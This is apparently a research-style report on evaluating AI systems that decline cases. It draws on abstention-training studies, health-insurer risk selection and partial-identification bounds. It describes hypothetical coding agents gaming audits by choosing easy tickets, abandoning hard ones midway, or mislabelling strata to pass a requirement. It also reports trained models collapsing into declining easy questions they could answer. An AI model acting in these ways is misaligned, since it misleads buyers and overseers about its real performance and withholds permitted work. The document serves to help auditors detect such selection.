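Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, examined TruthRL, a training method that by default uses the scheme with λ = 1. They trained three models with it and tested each on three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of the questions that the trained models declined were ones that the same models had got wrong before training. This is strong selection, but an outside filter on the untrained models did just as well, at 84.6%. It withheld an answer when several samples of it disagreed in meaning. A simpler filter based on the model's raw probabilities reached 59.5%. The trained models made fewer errors than the best filter allowed at the same attempt rate, but only because training had also improved their answers. The study does not report how well the untrained models chose by themselves,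 so it cannot show how much training strengthened their own selection.

The size of the reward had surprisingly little effect. Zhang and colleagues varied what the model earned for declining, while a correct answer still earned 1 and an error −1. If declining earns r, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. The attempt rates below should therefore fall sharply from top to bottom:

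| Reward for declining | Chance needed to answer | Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B, PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 73.9% | 20.3% | 38.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 72.7% | 20.1% | 43.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 72.7% | 19.0% | 45.5% |

In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, the attempt rate changed by less than 5 points. The exception was Llama on PopQA, which answered more questions when the reward for declining was higher. Zhang and colleagues note that in other recent studies, too, attempt rates tend to fall within a narrow, cautious range even when the incentives differ.

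Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, offer an explanation for such collapses. Let a be the probability that the model answers a question. Training adjusts the model in proportion to how much the expected reward changes, and here that is

a(1 − a) × [(1 + λ)q − λ].

When the training questions are hard on average, the model first learns to answer less. Its probability of answering, a, falls for both easy and hard questions because the same internal mechanisms handle both. Once a is close to zero, the factor a(1 − a) is also close to zero, so the model hardly learns from easy questions that it should be answering. Developers normally add a penalty that holds the model near its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that the pull from this penalty shrinks by the same factor. The average reward climbs towards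 zero as errors disappear, so the model appears to be improving on the training curve.

The researchers tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a mix of easy and hard questions. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When made to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When the researchers removed the rewards for the hard questions in a comparison run, the median stayed at 1.000. All three repetitions gave the same result. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering fell just as quickly, stayed low for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. The researchers built the training mix so that answering everything would lose points, which may not be true of the data developers normally use.

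A model that declines nearly everything has no useful preference for easy cases. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) predicted when this would happen on grade-school mathematics. Their model answered 70.1% of the problems correctly before training. They expected it to stop answering once the penalty exceeded p/(1 − p), where p is that success rate, which gives a limit of about 2.3. In two runs with a penalty of about 9, the model ended up answering at most 3% of the problems. In one run with a penalty of about 3, also above the limit, it kept answering, which they attribute to its accuracy improving during training. The average success rate determined whether the model kept answering, even though the scheme should in principle apply to each problem separately.

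Some training algorithms change how confident a model must be before it answers rather than declines. GRPO, which is widely used, has the model respond to the same question G times, then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model answers once and declines the other G − 1 times. After the division, the answer scores +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong. Che and colleagues point out that λ, the developer's penalty for a wrong answer, has cancelled out. Whatever its value, the model learns to answer when its chance of being right is above 50%. An auditor who knows the reward scheme therefore cannot infer from it which cases the system will decline.

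### When models do not follow the stated rule

Putting the scoring rule in the prompt takes fewer resources than training, but models often follow it poorly. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on a rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an error and t for declining. This rule is equivalent to the scheme above with λ = t/(1 − t), and the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t.

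With the threshold t at 0.75, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With the line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them decline more, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the rate fell by 5.5 points, and in the worst case a model made inconsistent choices on 40% of the questions, such as declining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one. Moon also gave the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers, but they still barely responded to the threshold.

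Training a model on several thresholds does not reliably fix this. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, raising the requested threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the attempt rate by only 2 points, and making the training reward depend on the threshold did not consistently help.

A model can ignore a stated threshold and still prefer questions it is likely to get right, but in Moon's models even that preference looked weak. They answered questions on which their stated confidence was above the threshold only about 6 percentage points more often than the rest. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o's choices followed its confidence more closely. The two results are hard to compare, though, because Moon asked the models for their confidence, while Kumaran and colleagues mainly measured it from answer probabilities. One line in a prompt can also more than quadruple the share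 of cases a model declines. This matters more to an auditor in practice, because two reports on the same system may then cover quite different sets of cases, even if the developer never meant to change which ones the system attempts.

Zhang et al. and Che et al. both recommend moving the decision to decline outside the model. The model answers every question, a separate step estimates its confidence, and the operator sets the threshold. In Zhang et al.'s experiments, this approach had an error rate about 1.5 points lower than TruthRL at the same attempt rate. It selects on expected success just as much, but it records an answer for every declined case, so someone could score those answers later.

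### Whether it happens in deployed systems

Nobody appears to have documented a deployed AI system that selects cases on unrecorded features while the cases it attempts match the full set on recorded covariates. Google's repair filter is not an example, because it visibly favoured long reports.

The closest match is GPT-4o in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. Topic, phrasing and the retrieval score were each very poor predictors of which questions it chose to answer. An auditor who recorded only those features would probably have found that the answered questions were similar to the full set in those respects, and reweighting would have left most of the 5.4-point gain. The researchers did not run such an audit. A gain of that size would matter only to a buyer whose requirement was close to the measured rate.

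The lack of a documented example is weak evidence that deployed systems do not select cases by unrecorded cues. Finding an example would require knowing how the system would have performed on the cases it declined. Operators seldom have a reason to find this out, especially when an audit has just shown that the case-mix is balanced.

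## What health insurers did when payment was adjusted for recorded risk

The closest thing to a documented case comes from American health insurance, where researchers could see what people had cost before an insurer enrolled them. Medicare is the public insurance programme for Americans over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. Its members can stay in traditional Medicare, where the government pays for each service they use, or join a private Medicare Advantage plan, which receives a fixed payment per member. The plan keeps what it does not spend, so it gains from members who cost less than the payment. It must accept every applicant in its area, but it can influence who applies through its advertising, extra benefits and choice of doctors.

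Before 2004, the payment depended mainly on a person's county and on demographic traits such as age and sex, which explained about 1% of the variation in costs. Healthy people were profitable, so plans attracted them. In 2004 Medicare began to phase in a formula that also uses the diagnoses doctors recorded in the previous year, grouped into 70 disease categories, to give each person a risk score. Plans are paid more for people with higher scores. The new score explained 11% of the variation in costs, but insurers can probably predict at least 20% to 25%. The government adjusted for recorded covariates, as an auditor would, while insurers could also use cues that the formula left out.

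### Why adjustment can shift selection

*How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?* (Brown, Duggan and colleagues, 2014) models how plans would respond to the reform. The simplest version has three equally common types of people. Before the reform, the government pays plans the average cost of everyone, and afterward it pays the average cost within each recorded category. A plan can also spend money to attract one particular type.

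| | Healthy | Cancer, in remission | Cancer, in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Cost of attracting them | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Payment before | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Plan's profit before | 2 | 0 | −7 |
| Payment after | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Plan's profit after | −1 | 1.5 | −5.5 |

Before the reform, the plan recruits healthy people, and the government pays 8 for care that costs 5. After it, the plan recruits people in remission, and the government pays 9.5 for care that costs 6. The overpayment rises from 3 to 3.5. It would have fallen to zero if the plan had kept recruiting healthy people.

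The model predicts that plans will select less on what the formula includes and more on what it leaves out. In the covariance split, selection between strata shrinks and selection within strata grows. Whether the total overpayment rises depends on how much costs vary within a category. If the two cancer types cost 7 and 12 instead of 6 and 13, the plan still recruits people in remission, but the overpayment is 2.5, less than before the reform.

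Actual costs vary much more among people with high risk scores. A plan receives about $3,500 for a person with a score of 0.5, so it cannot gain more than that even if the person needs no care. Among people with a score of 2, a plan that avoided the most expensive tenth would gain over $5,000 per member on average, and at a score of 5 it would gain over $9,000. Thomas Scully, who ran the Medicare agency from 2001 to 2003, said that "you can't make an $8,000 margin when Medicare is paying you $8,000". The reform paid more for sicker people, which made it worthwhile for plans to look for those among them whose care would cost less than the payment.

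### What the plans' new members looked like

Brown and colleagues tested the model on a national survey of about 11,000 Medicare members a year from 1994 to 2006, linked to their medical claims. Private plans did not report their costs, so the researchers looked at people who were in traditional Medicare for a full year and compared those who then joined a private plan with those who stayed. They calculated each person's score under the new formula, including for years before it existed, and checked whether the gap between joiners and stayers changed after 2003.

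| Joiners compared with stayers | Gap before the reform | Change after it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score (average about 1.15) | 0.305 lower | rose by 0.106 |
| Cost in the previous year | $2,847 lower | fell by $173, not significant |
| Cost given the risk score | $172 higher, not significant | fell by $1,218 |

The joiners' risk scores moved about a third of the way towards those of the stayers, but their actual costs stayed just as far below, so their costs fell relative to their scores. Selection on the recorded features fell while selection on the rest rose, which undermines any method that assumes the two rise and fall together. The evidence is only moderately strong, because the survey included only about 1,500 people moving to a plan. The fall in cost given the score is about twice its standard error, and the rise in the scores is slightly smaller relative to its own.

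Brown and colleagues used deaths as a stand-in for costs to estimate overpayments for all members, including those who had been in a plan for years. Plan members were less likely to die in a given year than other people with the same score, and this gap widened by 0.6 percentage points when the new score replaced the old one. Because people who die in a given year have much higher spending, they estimated that overpayment rose by $317 per member per year. Their larger estimate of $736 to $988 also includes general increases in plan payments, which were unrelated to selection and make up more than half of it. In an earlier working paper of the same name, Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2011) had estimated a much larger rise of about $1,500 per person. Their main conclusion in the published paper is more cautious. They found no evidence that the reform reduced overpayments on balance.

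How plans found these members is less clear, but one disease category offers a clue. It combined breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, even though breast cancer costs about $1,900 a year less to treat than prostate cancer. The formula therefore paid too much for most women in the category. After the reform, women in this category became more likely to join a plan, but men did not. Medicare had data on each person's sex and diagnosis, but its formula used the same cost for this category for both sexes. An auditor who adjusts for two covariates separately, rather than for each combination of them, can miss selection on the combination in the same way.

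### Why other researchers judged the reform a success

Newhouse, Price and colleagues (2012), in *Steps to reduce favorable risk selection in Medicare Advantage largely succeeded*, reached the opposite conclusion using predicted spending and death rates. At the start of the reform, people who joined Medicare Advantage had risk scores about 10% below those of people who stayed in traditional Medicare. By 2008 the gap was 3%. Brown and colleagues' model predicts this narrowing, so it doesn't contradict their account, but the death rates are harder to reconcile with it. In 1998, after adjustment for age, sex and low-income status, people who had been in a plan for at least five years had a death rate 11% lower than people in traditional Medicare. By 2008 the difference was 1% and could have been due to chance.

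A more direct test compares members' costs with what their scores implied. Newhouse, Price and colleagues (2014) repeated this comparison in *How Much Favorable Selection Is Left in Medicare Advantage?*, using a 20% sample of all Medicare claims, with tens of thousands of joiners in most years. They left out people who had qualified through disability, received Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) or lived in institutions. Among the rest, joiners cost an average of $284 less than their scores implied in 2001 and 2002, and $320 less from 2006 to 2010. The difference between the two periods is well within the margin of error.

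Part of the disagreement is about timing. The larger sample also shows joiners' costs falling relative to their risk scores between 2003 and 2005, which is most of the earlier study's post-reform period. Newhouse and colleagues doubt that plans were responsible. The old formula still determined much of the payment in those years, so a low-cost cancer patient might have been less profitable than a healthy person. If plans had been exploiting the new formula, selection should have grown as that formula's share of the payment increased, but it fell back.

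Brown and colleagues offer rising general payments as a possible answer. These payments to plans rose from 108% of traditional Medicare's costs in 2004–2006 to at least 113% in 2007–2009, and in their model a plan that earns enough on everyone stops paying to attract particular people. They also cite an official analysis of all Medicare members that found nearly the same degree of selection given the score in 2007 and 2008. From 2006, Medicare also restricted when members could leave a plan, so the later figures reflect two reforms.

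The two groups also measured the old system differently. Newhouse and colleagues found that before the reform, joiners cost about $1,964 less than stayers after adjustment for age and sex alone. By comparison, the remaining $320 is a large improvement. Brown and colleagues used data on deaths and found that the old formula already accounted for most of the difference between plan members and others. Age predicts death well but predicts cost poorly, so their method may have made the old formula look better than it was. The claims data probably give a better estimate of the overpayment, although they cover only people who had just joined.

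Newhouse and colleagues also offer an innocent explanation for the selection that remained. People with several illnesses see more doctors, and traditional Medicare lets them use almost any doctor, while a private plan restricts the choice. The sickest people in each disease category may therefore stay away from private plans even if the plans do nothing to discourage them. (Newhouse disclosed that he was a director of Aetna, which sells such plans.)

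The dispute is now mainly about how large hidden selection is. Bozzi, Caplan and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage*, estimate that selection the formula misses raised payments to plans by 4.9% to 5.8% a year from 2020 to 2022. Official estimates for the same years run from 10% to 15%. Bozzi and colleagues work for Humana, an insurer with an interest in a low figure, but even their estimate is well above zero. The evidence is therefore strong that hidden selection persisted after risk adjustment, though mixed on whether adjustment increased it.

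A better payment formula may not remove much of the remaining overpayment from selection. In simulations reported in *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*, a more accurate risk score reduced it by only 16% to 21%.

### Selection after enrolment

Most of these comparisons concern people joining a plan, but a plan also benefits when expensive members leave. Park, Basu and colleagues (2017), in *Service-level Selection*, found that after the reform, plans did less to avoid costly people at enrolment, while members who were costly for their level of illness became more likely to leave. They trace this to copayments, the share of a bill the patient pays. Between 2001–2003 and 2007–2009, plans raised copayments most for services unprofitable members tend to need, such as ambulances and hospital stays. Park and colleagues estimate that this saved the plans $5.2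 billion in 2007–2009 by passing the costs back to the government.

This evidence weakens the favourable verdict, and Newhouse and colleagues acknowledged that focusing on joiners might make their conclusions somewhat optimistic. An AI agent could produce a similar pattern by starting a ticket and abandoning it once the repair proved difficult. If the owner counts only completed runs as attempts, the agent has selected its cases knowing much more about them than it did at the start. An auditor should therefore count every ticket the agent opened.

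### Recording more illness in the same people

A plan can also raise its payments without changing its membership, by recording more diagnoses. Where a doctor in traditional Medicare writes "diabetes", a plan may record "diabetes with complications", which brings a higher payment. Researchers use the term "coding intensity" for how thoroughly diagnoses are recorded. More intensive coding, like selection, makes members' costs low relative to their risk scores, but it does so by changing the recorded covariates rather than who is enrolled.

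Between 2004 and 2006, the average risk score rose by 12% in private plans and by 1% in traditional Medicare. Either response could have contributed to that gap. Comparing joiners with stayers avoids this problem, because a joiner's first score is based on diagnoses from traditional Medicare, before the plan could record any. Medicare has since introduced a formula, starting in 2024, to limit the effect of coding. Marr, Ryan and Meyers (2026), in *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers*, found that it lowers plans' average risk scores by 5.8%.

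An AI agent could cause the same error if it supplied the labels the auditor uses. The second agent in the ticket trial avoided long tickets and failed the audit with a reweighted rate of 70%. Suppose the strata were "simple" and "complex" instead of short and long, with the same counts, and the agent assigned the labels itself. If it labeled as complex 150 of the 400 simple tickets it attempted, and fixed 90% of those 150 as usual, its reweighted rate would rise to 75.1%, enough to pass the buyer's 75% requirement without fixing any more tickets. The auditor can prevent this by assigning the labels independently of the agent.

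### From insurers to AI systems

Insurers knew which features the formula covered, and an AI developer may know which covariates an auditor records, unless the auditor keeps some of them secret. In the ticket trial, the agent that avoided long tickets resembles a plan before the reform, and the agent that chose tickets with logs resembles a plan after it. Replacing the first agent with the second would raise the reweighted rate from 70% to 82.5% but lower the full-set success rate from 70% to 67.5%. A developer could make this replacement simply by keeping whichever version had the better reweighted rate.

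Insurers could predict perhaps twice as much of the variation in costs as the risk-adjustment formula explained. The information gap between an AI system and an auditor may be wider when the auditor has coded only a few features of each case.

Greater variation also matters when an agent selects cases, but chances of success vary differently from medical costs. Costs have no upper limit, while a chance of success must lie between 0 and 1, so the chances within a stratum can vary most when their average is near 50%. At that average, their standard deviation can reach 50 percentage points, compared with 30 when the average is 90%. An agent that stops avoiding a hard stratum may therefore gain more from hidden selection there than it did among easy cases.

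However, patients also choose their plans, so Newhouse and colleagues could attribute some of the remaining selection to sick people's preference for a wide choice of doctors. When a buyer sends an agent every ticket and records which ones it declines, the selection can't be explained this way, because tickets don't choose their agents. If programmers decide which tickets to send, their choices could again explain some of the selection, because they may keep the hardest tickets for themselves.

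## Bounds on performance over the declined cases

Researchers could detect hidden selection by insurers because they had records of what people cost before joining a plan. The buyer of the coding agent has no comparable records for the 400 tickets that the agent declined. But the success rate on those tickets must be between 0% and 100%, and this alone limits the possible success rate on the full set. Economists use the term partial identification for reporting every value that fits the data, instead of adding an assumption strong enough to produce a single number.

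### The worst case and the best case

Manski (1989), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, showed that if an outcome has known limits, an analyst can put limits on its average even when some of the outcomes are missing. For a system that may decline cases,

full-set success rate = p × (attempted success rate) + (1 − p) × (success rate the declined cases would have had).

The first product is the number of successes divided by the number of all cases, which the buyer knows. The last factor is unknown but lies between 0 and 1. Setting it to each extreme gives

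successes/all cases ≤ full-set success rate ≤ successes/all cases + (1 − p).

In the ticket trial the agent fixed 495 of 1,000 tickets and declined 40%, so its success rate on the full set is between 49.5% and 89.5%. This interval contains the true rate of 67.5%, the audit's 82.5% and the buyer's 75%, and nothing in the trial makes a value in the middle more likely than one near the ends. The selection gain could be anything from −7 to 33 points, so without a further assumption the buyer cannot tell whether the agent favoured easy tickets.

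These bounds require neither the missing-at-random assumption nor overlap. If an agent refused every long ticket, the auditor would enter a range of 0% to 100% for that stratum. Recording more covariates doesn't narrow the bounds, because their width always equals the share of cases declined. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026), a hospital study, gives the same formulas separately for patients with each set of characteristics. Doing this for the tickets gives 54% to 94% for short ones and 45% to 85% for long ones, which again average to 49.5% to 89.5%.

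*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) tested several bounding methods on simulated data. Manski's bounds contained the true effect in nearly every run but were conservative.

The question-answering experiment by Kumaran and colleagues allows a check on real models, because each model answered the same 1,000 questions with and without the option to decline:

| Model | Declined | Worst-case interval | Success on answered questions | Success when it had to answer |
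|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 30.0% to 86.6% | 69.1% | 63.7% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 40.1% to 83.9% | 71.4% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 41.6% to 68.8% | 57.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 13.8% to 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.7% |

(The fourth column follows from the counts of right and wrong answers. For Qwen and Gemma, the paper prints somewhat higher rates that do not match its own counts.)

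The comparison is approximate because the two prompts differed in more than the option to decline. If the models' preferred answers had stayed the same under both prompts, the intervals would necessarily have contained the measured rate. All four do contain it, which suggests that the change of prompt did not alter the answers drastically but is weak evidence for anything else.

Where the measured rate falls within the interval is more informative. To match it, the models would have had to be right on 50% to 66% of the questions they declined, which is far from both 0% and 100%. The midpoint can still be a poor estimate. For Google's repair agent with its filter, the worst-case interval is 4.7% to 82.3%, with a midpoint of 43.5%, but the measured full-set rate was 11.29%.

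### Narrowing the interval one assumption at a time

The auditor must assume something about the declined cases to narrow the interval. Manski states the drawback as a law in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." It makes sense to start with the weakest assumption that might be enough and report the interval after each addition, so that a reader who rejects one assumption can still use the interval reported before it was added. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls the study of increasingly strong assumptions the pillar of Manski's approach.

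A natural first assumption is that declined cases are no easier for the system than attempted cases in the same stratum. The agent fixed 90% of the short tickets it attempted, so under this assumption it would have fixed at most 180 of the 200 short ones it declined. By the same reasoning, it would have fixed at most 150 of the 200 long ones it declined. The upper bound falls to 825 fixes in 1,000 tickets, and the interval becomes 49.5% to 82.5%.

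The new upper bound equals the audit's reweighted rate. An auditor who assumes only that the declined tickets would have gone no better than the attempted ones, rather than equally well, can use the same calculation but must treat the result as a maximum.

Covariates now affect the upper bound. The second agent, which avoided long tickets, has a worst-case interval of 46% to 86%. If its declined tickets were no easier than attempted ones of the same length, the upper bound is 70%, and the buyer can reject it for falling short of 75%. If the auditor made the same assumption without splitting tickets by length, the upper bound would be 76.7%, and the buyer could not reject it. However, a stratum with no attempts has no observed success rate to use as a maximum, so the auditor must still allow for 100% success there.

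The assumption holds overall for the four models in the table, since each had a higher success rate on the questions it chose to answer than when it had to answer all of them. Gemma's margin was only 2 points, which could be chance. The assumption also holds for Google's filter, where the success rate was lower on the declined bugs.

An upper limit on the success rate over declined cases can be too low when the system declines cases for reasons other than expected failure. Suppose the owner forbids the agent to touch code that handles payments, and 100 of the declined tickets, half of them short, concern payments. Some of these may be easy, such as correcting a misspelled label on a button. The auditor can allow a success rate of up to 100% on those 100 tickets and keep the limits of 90% and 75% for the rest. The upper bound then rises only from 82.5% to about 84%. If the agent itself reports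 why it declined each ticket, a false reason could raise the upper bound but not the lower one, so it would not mislead a buyer who relies on the lower bound.

Raising the lower bound is harder, because the auditor needs a reason to think that the system would have succeeded on some declined cases. Multiple-choice tests provide one because, unlike repair tickets, they have a known success rate for random guessing. If GPT-4o would have done at least as well as guessing among four options on the questions it declined, its lower bound rises from 30.0% to about 44%.

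Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, describe two other sources of information. One is a substitute outcome that is available for every case. A bank that refused someone a loan may still be able to see whether that person defaulted on other debts. For the tickets, the auditor might use an older agent's results on the declined ones, though only after showing how closely the two agents' successes go together. (Bounds can also depend on a chosen limit to the strength of hidden selection, which is the business of sensitivity analysis.)

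The other source is random assignment of cases to decision-makers who differ in how many they accept. An owner could imitate this by running the same agent under two rules for declining and assigning tickets to the rules at random. If the rule affects only which tickets the agent attempts, both batches have the same full-set success rate apart from chance, and that rate must lie in both intervals. Suppose that under a looser rule the agent attempts all 500 tickets with logs and 300 of the 500 without. Its expected number of fixes is 585, which gives an interval of 58.5% to 78.5%. That interval excludes the audit's 82.5% without any assumption about which tickets the agent declined.

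### Comparing two systems

A buyer choosing between two systems would like one interval to lie entirely above the other. The first system's interval lies entirely above the second's only if the first system's successes and the second system's failures, each as a share of all cases, add up to more than 100%. If each system attempts half the cases or fewer, the sum cannot exceed 100%, so the intervals always overlap.

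The bounds do not quite show which of OpenAI's two models is more accurate on the SimpleQA test. If each had answered every question, the older o4-mini, which attempted nearly all of them, would have scored between 24% and 25%, and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined about half, between 22% and 74%. If the questions the newer model declined were no easier for it than those it answered, its upper bound falls to 46%. Its accuracy might therefore be slightly lower than the older model's or nearly twice as high.

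Another method, from labour economics, compares two groups only on the cases that both would attempt, rather than on the full set. Lee (2005) used it in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* to study Job Corps, an American job-training programme. Only people with jobs have wages to compare, and the training may have helped some people get jobs. Lee therefore estimated the effect on wages for people who would have had a job with or without the training. The results suggested that the programme raised wages.

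Suppose a buyer divides tickets at random between the first agent and a third one. The first attempts 60% of its batch and fixes 82.5% of those. The third attempts 80% and fixes 70% of those. Lee's method requires monotonicity, which here means that the third agent would attempt every ticket that the first would. If so, three-quarters of the third agent's attempts are on tickets that the first would also have attempted. The buyer doesn't know which ones they are, so the method removes a quarter of the attempts in the two most extreme ways:

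- If every removed attempt was a failure, the third agent's success rate on the shared tickets is 70/75, or 93.3%.
- If every removed attempt was a success, its rate on them is 45/75, or 60%.

On the shared tickets, the first agent is therefore between 10.8 points worse and 22.5 points better than the second. On the full set, the worst-case intervals put it between 26.5 points worse and 33.5 points better. Lee's range is narrower partly because it excludes every ticket that either agent would decline, which are the tickets the buyer is worried about.

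Monotonicity holds exactly for the two image classifiers that Choe and colleagues compared. They differed only in their confidence threshold, so the looser one attempted every picture that the stricter one did. Monotonicity fails when systems use different cues to decide which cases to attempt. One agent may look for logs while another looks for tickets that name the faulty file, and each will then attempt some tickets that the other declines. Rambachan and colleagues consider monotonicity particularly unlikely when cases are randomly assigned to different decision-makers, such as judges.

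A failure of monotonicity can be hard to notice from the bounds. The first and second agents both attempt 60% of their tickets. Under monotonicity they would have to attempt exactly the same ones, so Lee's method removes none and the bounds shrink to a single figure, 5.8 points in favour of the first agent. But the second agent favoured short tickets and the first did not, so they cannot have attempted the same ones. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) gives an example in which a treatment has no effect and monotonicity does not hold exactly. Lee's bounds there run from 0.02 to 1.46, so they exclude the true effect, zero.

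*Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) found signs in one of its examples that monotonicity may fail across the whole sample, so it assumes monotonicity only among people with the same recorded characteristics. For the two agents, this would mean that the second attempts every short ticket the first would, and the first attempts every long ticket the second would. Under this assumption, the first agent is between 1 point worse and 22 points better than the second. This range is more believable than the exact figure of 5.8, but the assumption still fails if the agents follow different cues among tickets of the same length. A buyer who can give both agents the same tickets doesn't need the method, because the records will show which tickets both attempted.

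### When only the right answer is missing

Much recent work on bounds concerns a slightly different problem, known as selective labels. A bank can use an algorithm to predict default for every applicant, but it learns who defaults only among those who receive a loan. For the applicants it rejects, the bank has a prediction but not the outcome needed to check it.

Comparing two algorithms is easier here because both have the same missing outcomes. Suppose an algorithm makes the same prediction for 100 similar applicants, outcomes are available for 80 of them, and it was wrong about 72 of those. Even if it was right about the other 20, it was wrong about 72 of the 100, and the opposite prediction would have been wrong about only 28. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, build a general test on this idea. They fill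 in every missing outcome as if the existing algorithm had been right. If another algorithm is still more accurate for each of two groups, and no less fair between them, they can construct an algorithm that is better than the existing one whatever the missing outcomes are. Their result requires no assumption about how cases were selected, but it applies only to yes-or-no outcomes and particular measures of error and fairness, and they have not yet published an application to real data.

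In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) tested interval comparisons on loans whose repayment was already known. He hid about 55% of the outcomes in 20 different ways, all of which depended on the outcome, and compared three default-prediction models by their average error over the worst 5% of cases. When the bounds allowed for the strength of selection he had used, the intervals did not overlap in 37 of 60 comparisons, and all 37 ranked the models correctly. The other 23 were undecided. When he instead assumed that outcomes were missing at random, he got an answer in all 120 comparisons across two settings of the error measure, but 16 were wrong. An auditor would not know the strength of selection and so should expect worse results from the bounds than Mansouri got.

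An AI system that declines a case usually produces no answer, so its performance on that case is missing and these comparisons do not apply. They would apply if a separate filter decided which cases to decline, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, and the operator kept the withheld answers. If two systems gave the same withheld answer to a case, both would be right or both wrong, so the case would not affect the difference between their performance.

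### Adding sampling error

The bounds so far do not account for sampling error. If the 1,000 tickets are a random sample of the work the agent will receive, both ends of the interval are estimates. The standard error is about 1.6 points for the lower bound, 49.5%, and about 1 point for the upper bound, 89.5%. Extending each end by 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of 46.4% to 91.4%, which should contain the whole worst-case interval in at least 95% of such trials.

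With 10,000 tickets, the extended interval would be 48.5% to 90.1%. Adding more tickets cannot make it narrower than 40 points unless the agent attempts a larger share. Mansouri shows the same pattern in simulations that limit the strength of hidden selection. As the sample grew from 1,000 to 100,000 cases, the average width of the interval, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.614 to 0.147, but the part that came from missing outcomes stayed at 0.095.

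Extending the bounds to allow for sampling error matters more when assumptions have narrowed them than when the interval is 40 points wide. In the loan experiment, intervals without this allowance contained the true value in only 11 to 14 of the 20 trials for each model and setting. After Mansouri widened them to reflect how much the estimates varied between parts of the data, they contained it in 19 or 20.

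For bounds that use covariates, the auditor must estimate a success rate for each stratum. When there are many covariates, Rambachan and colleagues fit a machine-learning model for these rates on one part of the data and estimate the bounds on another, so that chance patterns in the training cases do not distort the bounds. The tickets fall into only two strata. The upper bound of 82.5% has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the extended interval is 46.4% to 85.5%.

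### Decisions that wide bounds can settle

A buyer can reject an extreme claim even when the interval is wide. If the owner said that the first agent could fix 95% of all tickets, the buyer could reject the claim without assuming anything about the declined ones, because even the extended upper bound is 91.4%. To reject the second agent for missing the 75% requirement, the buyer must assume only that its declined tickets were no easier than attempted ones of the same length. Under that assumption, its upper bound is 70%, or 73.8% after allowing for sampling error, which is still below the requirement. The buyer can't tell whether the first agent meets the requirement, because 75% lies inside its interval with or without that assumption.

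To accept a system without any assumption, the buyer needs the lower bound to meet the requirement. Since the lower bound is the attempt rate multiplied by the attempted success rate, this sets a minimum attempt rate:

p ≥ required rate / attempted success rate.

An agent that fixes 82.5% of the tickets it attempts would have to attempt at least 91% of all tickets to guarantee 75% overall. If it fixed 95% of those it attempted, it would have to attempt at least 79%. The buyer's contract could require 750 fixes per 1,000 tickets received, plus a margin for chance, and count declined tickets as failures. The first agent could not meet this requirement by choosing its tickets differently, because it would be expected to fix only 675 even if it attempted all 1,000.

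The rule doesn't exclude any agent that could fix 75% of the full set and is willing to attempt every ticket. But it gives agents a reason to attempt tickets they will probably fail, which brings back the reviewing work that Google's filter was meant to avoid. A buyer who also wants to avoid that work could pay a small amount for each declined ticket and charge for each failed repair, while still counting both as failures when checking the 75% requirement.

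## Sensitivity analysis: how strong hidden selection would have to be

The buyer cannot tell from the worst-case interval whether the first agent meets the 75% requirement. Sensitivity analysis instead starts with the claim that the agent does meet it and works out how strong hidden selection would have to be to make that claim false. The buyer can then judge whether selection that strong is believable.

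The approach goes back to the dispute over smoking. In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain why smokers get more lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied a year later that the predisposition would have to be nine times as common in smokers as in non-smokers to explain the whole association (recounted in Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017, *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*). That seemed unlikely, which strengthened the evidence against smoking. Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2026), in *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous*, call a break-even value of this kind a breakdown point and recommend reporting it beside the main estimate.

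Cornfield's reply combined a calculation with some outside knowledge about genes. An auditor can do the calculation for an AI system but may know very little about how strongly the system selects.

### Limiting the gap in success rates

The easiest sensitivity parameter to understand is the gap between the success rate on attempted cases and the rate that declined cases with the same recorded covariates would have had. If the gap is averaged over all declined cases,

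full-set success rate = reweighted rate − (1 − p) × average gap.

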